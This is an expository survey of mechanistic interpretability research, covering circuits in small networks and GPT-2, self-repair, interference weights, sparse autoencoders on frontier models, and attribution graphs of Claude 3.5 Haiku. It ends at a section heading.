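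If they are right, the 2023 account of the original network also needs correcting. Nanda and colleagues modeled its neurons using products of waves in a and b, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the first-layer neurons mostly receive sums of such waves. Both sides agree that the numbers lie on circles, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network. The two sides disagree about how a network gets from the circles to the sum, so researchers were still revising the middle steps of a very thorough explanation of a one-layer network nearly three years after it appeared.

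### The indirect-object circuit

A network trained on a single task may be unusually tidy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead studied GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was indirect-object identification. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". A simple procedure gives the answer: list the names so far, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other.

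To find the heads that carry out this procedure, the team worked backward from the output. They replaced what one head sent along a particular route with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, the route mattered, and the team then looked for the heads that fed into it. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
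|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the earlier one and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
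| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if researchers disable the regular name movers |

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. When they fixed every head outside the circuit at an average value, 87 percent of the gap remained.

This figure overstates how much they had explained. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well. The team also ran a harder test of completeness, in which removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. A deliberate search found sets of heads for which the results differed by up to 3.09, most of the original gap. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, with no obvious reason for the grouping. The model evidently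 contained relevant components that the circuit left out.

The MLPs were the largest omission. Disabling any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running normally in all their main experiments, so their circuit maps only the attention heads. It also covers only the choice between two names, although the model gave the correct name a probability of just 49 percent on average.

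The explanation did lead to one successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. The team acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without studying the circuit. On the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the explanation had not covered.

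Later work undermined the 87 percent figure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes of method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues disabled connections instead, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable choices produced scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average, but not on many individual sentences.

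They also argued that some of these disagreements have no correct resolution, because the way researchers disable components helps define the task. Replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, but replacing it with zero does not, so the two methods test for different circuits. Researchers were still using the task as a benchmark in 2026, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but the original circuit is better described as a detailed partial explanation than a complete one.

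### An early attempt at scale

Google DeepMind tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model about 600 times larger. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla finds the letter that labels the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, leaving aside how it knows which answer is correct. A 7-billion-parameter version could not find the right letter, so the behavior did not exist in the smaller models that researchers usually studied.

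The final steps were fairly easy to locate. The team identified 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, that accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect favoring the correct letter. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the first question's letter, so these components largely determined its choice. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other heads, which the team called content gatherers, pass them information from the text of that answer.

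Lieberum and colleagues had more trouble explaining what information the correct letter heads use. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with *keys* at earlier positions to decide where to attend. The team found that they could compress these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. The three dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in the list (first, second and so on). To test this, the team changed the questions. Using different separators or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The three dimensions therefore represented partly a position in a list and partly the specific letters A to D.

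This study had mixed results, though Hendrycks and Hiscott cite it as a failure. The methods for locating components worked on a model of this size, and the explanation held under some changes of format. But the team did not find most of the circuit and had not looked inside any MLP. The two components with the largest direct effect also had a much smaller overall effect than expected, and the team could not explain why. When they tried to write a correct letter head as a short program, they had to choose between a readable version and an accurate one.

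Researchers have since claimed to have found mechanisms in larger or more recent models. For example, an October 2025 paper in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, proposes an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. The paper covers only this behavior, so even a complete account of it would leave most of the model unexplained.

### Self-repair

Part of the difficulty is that disabling some components of a model can change what others do. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the gap between the model's scores for the two names shrank by only 5 percent. They had expected performance on the indirect-object task to collapse, but the backup heads had started copying the name. Someone who saw only this experiment would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

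Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the compensation to the two negative name movers. These heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are disabled.

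Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on general text in models of several families and sizes. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how much the score changes after they replace the head's output:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score. If nothing compensated, replacing its output with unrelated material would lower the score by about 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

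Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its extent varied unpredictably. For the same head, later components might compensate for most of the loss on one token and almost none on the next. Sometimes they overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. One cause was that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its scores. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this may account for about 30 percent of the compensation. They traced another part to small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel earlier outputs, but the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

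An explanation can include backup routes, as the indirect-object circuit does. Finding them all is hard, because a backup may appear only when researchers disable the right combination of other components. The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million possible combinations, so Wang and colleagues had to sample them. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behavior had distorted some of their results on Chinchilla, where they could not check nearly as thoroughly.

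### Too many parts

The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of components. An attention head can feed directly through the residual stream into any head in a later layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 such pairs, while Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and nearly 13 million pairs. The number of routes from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left out tests that treat each route separately because such tests are often impractical.

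These counts treat an attention head as a single unit and leave out the neurons inside the MLPs. Smaller units can be easier to understand, but a circuit needs more of them. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used sparse-autoencoder features to build circuits for sentence processing. One circuit in Gemma, a small open model from Google, had a faithfulness score of 0.07, where 1 would match the full model. The score rose slowly with more features, which suggests that the full mechanism involves many more features than the circuit contained.

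Size alone would be less of a problem if researchers could automate the work. Nanda et al. and Lieberum et al. both called for automation because their analyses had taken a great deal of manual effort. A program can search for important components much faster than a person can, but the components still need interpreting, which Lieberum et al. found harder than locating them.

### Interference weights

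If researchers found a perfect set of features, they could try to read the model's weights directly, as a list of how strongly each feature promotes or suppresses every other. Such a list would apply to every prompt, which is the goal of the ambitious program. But features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Their directions must overlap, so a feature has some effect on many others with which it has no useful connection. Anthropic's researchers call these accidental connections *interference weights*. An interference weight can be large, and nothing about it shows that it is accidental.

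In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured the problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the MLP, with 4,096 features. They then multiplied out the model's matrices to get a separate *virtual weight* for each direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including connections that run through attention. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded version computes the same outputs as the original, but it has about 331 million weights, more than 100 times as many.

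Turner and colleagues gave these weights two scores. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight that leads straight to an output token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ v² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where v is the virtual weight, s is how active its source is, and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. If the target is never plausible while the source is active, p stays close to zero, and even a huge weight is ineffective. *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when researchers remove the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts text better without it.

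One example is the token "IN" near the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can only make predictions worse, yet someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would see it first. Other parts of the model counteract it, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from the same token. Bad features cannot explain this case, because the connection runs directly from an input token to an output token.

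Large weights can also mislead when their effects cancel out. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from position in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Attention also carries a signal from the surrounding code, which is about as strong at other blank space as at line breaks. The feature is mostly inactive at other blank space because those tokens have strong negative weights, so it needs more input from attention to activate there.

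Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights while increasing the loss by only about 0.01, from a starting value of 3.38. Removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range, where they could not be told apart by effectiveness.

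Keeping 15 percent of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the team cut the total to roughly the original model's parameter count, performance suffered badly. They also measured helpfulness directly on a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights and found that 47.6 percent helped on average. Most of these helped very little, and 2.4 percent of all the virtual weights would be enough to keep 90 percent of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights for a single-layer model.

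Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference will not by itself produce a readable model. They think the main problem is their choice of units, and that other units might give a much shorter description of the same model. For instance, if the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, a few rules about those categories could replace thousands of weights between individual tokens. Their transcoder also had several polysemantic features, so better features might help. Nobody has yet found a set of units that makes the description short, and the team says its measurements do not scale well to frontier models. Gao and colleagues instead train models from the start to have mostly zero weights.

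Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by giving up on a description that covers every prompt. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, and so are the accidental connections between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain a model's behavior one prompt at a time.

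## Sparse dictionaries trained on frontier models

Attribution graphs trace how a model's features affect one another, so researchers first need a way to find the features. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which concepts to look for. Early dictionaries covered small models, but in May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published results for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, showing that the method runs on frontier models. These results didn't establish whether the features are the units in which those models compute, and most tests since then have lowered expectations.

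### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method relies on the hypotheses that models store concepts in superposition and that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If both are right, the activations at any token are roughly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The autoencoder is meant to recover the directions and strengths from that sum.

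It starts with the list of activations at one token, x. The *encoder* multiplies x by a set of learned weights for each feature, adds a learned constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. This gives the strength of feature i:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

The *decoder* holds a direction d_i for each feature. It adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant c, to produce a reconstruction of the original activations:

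x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimize a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. It includes the length of each direction, |d_i|, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Nobody knows the right balance, because neither term measures whether people can understand the features or whether the model uses them.

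The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths. Suppose one feature is active, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a, and the autoencoder assigns it a strength of f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If a is 10 and λ is 5, the autoencoder will learn to assign a strength of 7.5. OpenAI's team avoided this by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero. Google DeepMind's recent dictionaries use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

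### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Dead features, which stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2 percent of the smallest dictionary, 35 percent of the middle one and 65 percent of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million live features.

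Many of the live features responded to recognizable concepts. The best known responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to a similar typo in an English sentence. Turning it up on correct code made Claude invent an error message, and turning it down on faulty code made Claude predict the corrected code's output. A third feature responded to functions that add numbers. When the researchers forced it on, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

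These interventions show that the features can change Claude's behavior in ways that match their labels. They are weaker evidence of how Claude normally uses the features, because the researchers set the activations well outside their usual range. The labels also fit strong activations better than weak ones. For example, the bridge feature activated weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept appears than whether the concept is present when the feature responds.

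The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own feature, and the chance passed 50 percent once the concept's frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected finding a full set for all layers to take far more computing power than training Claude had, and concluded that the field needed much more efficient methods.

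A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They largely solved the problem of dead features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7 percent of the features were dead, compared with up to 90 percent in experiments without these measures.

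When the team replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, the loss recovered was 98.2 percent. But the altered model's loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, even though the replacement affected only one layer.

In both projects, reconstruction error fell smoothly as dictionaries grew, so researchers could forecast how far it would fall with more computing power. But Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. The curves also fit better when they included a minimum error that scaling could not remove. One possible reason is that activations contain some structure, or noise, that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

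Neither team could check its features against a list of the model's real features, because no such list exists. Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are real either. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every activation perfectly by having a separate direction for each possible case.

### Gemma Scope 2

The 2024 projects each covered one layer of a closed model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for every layer of its open Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned for chat (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Even the largest model was well behind the frontier at the time.

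Each layer has separate sparse autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders that approximate the MLP. The dictionaries trained at every layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the residual-stream dictionaries at four layers of each model have up to about 1 million. The release also includes crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for four layers together, because a single feature may be spread over several layers. For the two smallest models, it also includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones.

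The team tried to fix a known flaw called *feature absorption*. A dictionary might contain one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Since the "lion" feature already accounts for that word, the L feature may stay inactive on it, and anyone relying on the L feature would miss an obvious case. The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, reports that the team trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations by itself and is known to reduce absorption.

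McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on any reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. They also write that they have become less excited about designing new kinds of sparse autoencoders and more interested in using existing ones, for example to investigate strange model behavior. Much of that change came from experiments the same group published in March 2025.

### Tests against simpler methods

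In those experiments, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested classifiers built on dictionary features on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They compared these with an ordinary classifier called a *linear probe*, which learns a weighted sum of all the activations from labeled examples. They thought a classifier limited to a few dictionary features would ignore accidental patterns in its training data.

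They trained both kinds of classifier on activations from the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The training data included harmless requests and harmful ones, some of them containing jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. The test data came from other sources and used different jailbreaks. The team scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

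The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers that used a single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the dictionaries' reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

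A single task could be a poor match for the method, so a broader study is stronger evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They focused on conditions where they expected dictionaries to help: few training examples, far more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

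To imitate a practitioner choosing a tool, they tried five standard methods on each task, picked the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated this with dictionary-based classifiers among the options. Choosing on validation data avoids crediting the dictionaries for lucky wins on the test data. With plenty of training data, they picked a dictionary-based classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. When data were scarce or unbalanced, they picked one more often, on up to 40 tasks, but the average still did not improve. In the tests with wrong labels or altered test data, validation scores would have been misleading, so they compared a dictionary-based classifier directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

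The team had hoped for a different result. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare with.

These failures are evidence against using dictionaries as detectors, but weaker evidence about whether models have features at all. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do worse than a linear probe on this task. Alternatively, the model might have the right concepts, but the dictionary may miss or distort them. The results fit both explanations. The team shifted its effort elsewhere anyway, reasoning that convincing successes would be easier to find if the method were a big step forward.

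Defenders of dictionaries instead emphasize their use for discovery, and the DeepMind experiment includes an example. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by checking punctuation. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without a dictionary, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

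Dictionaries may have a clearer advantage when researchers have only a handful of examples and want to understand or steer a model. Templeton and colleagues built ordinary probes from the same few prompts they had used to find certain features. They could not interpret any of the probes, and most failed to steer Claude as expected, even where the features had worked. They tested only a few cases and said it was still unclear whether the advantage matters in practice.

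### Different dictionaries from the same data

If dictionaries recover a model's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and measured each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

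Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,000 features for Pythia, an open model with 160 million parameters, shared 42 percent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear explanations, so a single training run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

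The overlap shrank as the dictionaries grew, which is a bad sign because larger dictionaries are needed to capture the features that smaller ones miss. But the overlap rose with longer training, and dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than those trained with TopK, so some of the instability comes from the training method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

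The features a dictionary contains also depend on its size. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any size could give a complete list of features that do not break down further. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others could replace features it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the larger dictionary's directions and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. A larger dictionary can thus add missing concepts while also combining existing ones into single features.

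The instability looks less serious in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). The main experiment used 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because these dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

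Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

The unstable features from different runs also occupied roughly the same part of the activation space. The runs seem to find the same important region but divide it differently, much as two people can describe positions on the same flat map using different pairs of axes. This is partly good news for the ambitious program, because a dictionary's most influential features are reproducible, at least in GPT-2. But an explanation that refers to an unstable feature depends on how one run divided the region, and another run would have divided it differently.

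### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Researchers often judge features by asking a language model to describe what activates each one, then checking whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. A high score does not prove that the feature reflects anything learned by the model being studied. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained plausible descriptions.

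Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the dictionary partly random instead. Using a layer of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, they gave each feature a random direction and then restricted how far training could move it. Its cosine similarity to the starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. They compared these restricted dictionaries with normally trained ones on four common tests, each with a maximum score of 1:

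| Test | Normal dictionary | Restricted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying concepts with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted dictionaries could still learn a lot. Their encoders were free to change, and a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature that was originally unrelated to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variance explained dropped to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to about 0.6, although classification with a single feature remained about as good. A dictionary can therefore pass these tests with mostly random directions, so passing them is weak evidence that it has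 found the model's features. This does not show that normal training achieves nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

They also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations, each made by adding up a few directions from a known set of 3,200. The autoencoders were trained to recover those directions. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67 percent of the variance. Because the activations were built from true features, this failure was a fault of the training method, not evidence against the idea of features.

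Real concepts vary widely in how often they occur. When the artificial features also varied in frequency, TopK recovered 43 percent of them and the other three methods 7 to 9 percent, though all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. The methods found the common features and missed the rare ones, much as the dictionaries trained on Claude lacked features for some London boroughs. Other researchers are now using artificial data to check the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect dictionary and deliberately damaged ones, which a sound benchmark should tell apart.

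Better training might fix many of these problems, but Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell which flaws are fixable and which are fundamental. Experiments on artificial data alone cannot settle this, because they assume that activations are sums of a few separate directions. The minimum error in the GPT-4 results may indicate that a frontier model's activations only partly fit this assumption. If so, even an ideal sparse autoencoder would leave some of the model unexplained.

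## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features lists a model's features but does not show which ones activate which others, or how a chain of them leads from a prompt to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing such chains in a production model. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features active on a single prompt, with arrows for each feature's direct effect on later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method and ran many of its tests on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model released in October 2024.

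### From transcoder to graph

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model. Tracing an effect from there through an MLP is hard because the effect of one input to an MLP depends on all its other inputs. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the whole MLP, so its features can replace the MLP when tracing effects through the model.

Anthropic used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

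a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is a learned encoder, and JumpReLU applies each feature's threshold. To reconstruct the MLP output at layer ℓ, the transcoder adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

D(1→ℓ) contains the directions that layer 1 features write at layer ℓ, D(2→ℓ) contains those for layer 2 features, and so on. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole series of single-layer features, which makes the graph shorter.

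The transcoders for Haiku had up to 30 million features across all layers. In the largest, an average of 235 features were active on each token. Replacing a model's MLPs with a transcoder gives a *replacement model*, whose errors build up from layer to layer. With the 18-layer model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, to exclude trivial cases. The 50 percent figure does not apply to Haiku, whose largest transcoder had a higher reconstruction error, at 21.7 percent compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model.

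To study a particular prompt, the team corrects these errors. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much each attention head attends to each position, the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream, and the gap between each MLP output and its reconstruction. They then freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values and add each gap back as an *error node*. The resulting *local replacement model* exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

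With attention and rescaling frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight. The virtual weight measures how strongly the directions that s writes match the direction that t reads, added up over every direct route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its *pre-activation*, the value it has before JumpReLU applies the threshold. Here is an example with invented numbers for a feature that represents Texas:

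| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Capital" feature | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Pre-activation | | | 2.4 |

If the threshold is 1, the Texas feature is active with a strength of 2.4. Without the Dallas feature, the sum would be 0.4, so the Texas feature would be inactive.

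Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and discards the least influential nodes and edges. The default settings typically keep a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges, while reducing the behavior explained by 20 percent. The trade-off depends on the settings. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 55 nodes had a completeness score of 0.70, and a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87.

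Researchers then label the remaining features by hand, mainly by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles into *supernodes*. In an acronym prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

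The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers inhibit or activate supernodes in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph implies.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have either identified the state first or memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

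The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the naming features then together activate features that promote the word "Austin". The shortcut is a set of direct positive edges from the Dallas features to the Austin features.

The team tested the longer route by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capital of another state. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals.

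They then made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". It had the same structure, with California features leading to "Sacramento". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Like the swap of France for China, this shows that later steps use the intermediate representation. Swaps to other places also changed the answer, though some places that are not US states required stronger activation.

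With attention frozen, inhibiting the Dallas features will almost automatically weaken any feature to which they have a strong direct edge, so this result is much less informative than whether the effect continues as predicted through further steps to the answer. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in Haiku's output as their most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

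### Rhymes, unfamiliar names and arithmetic

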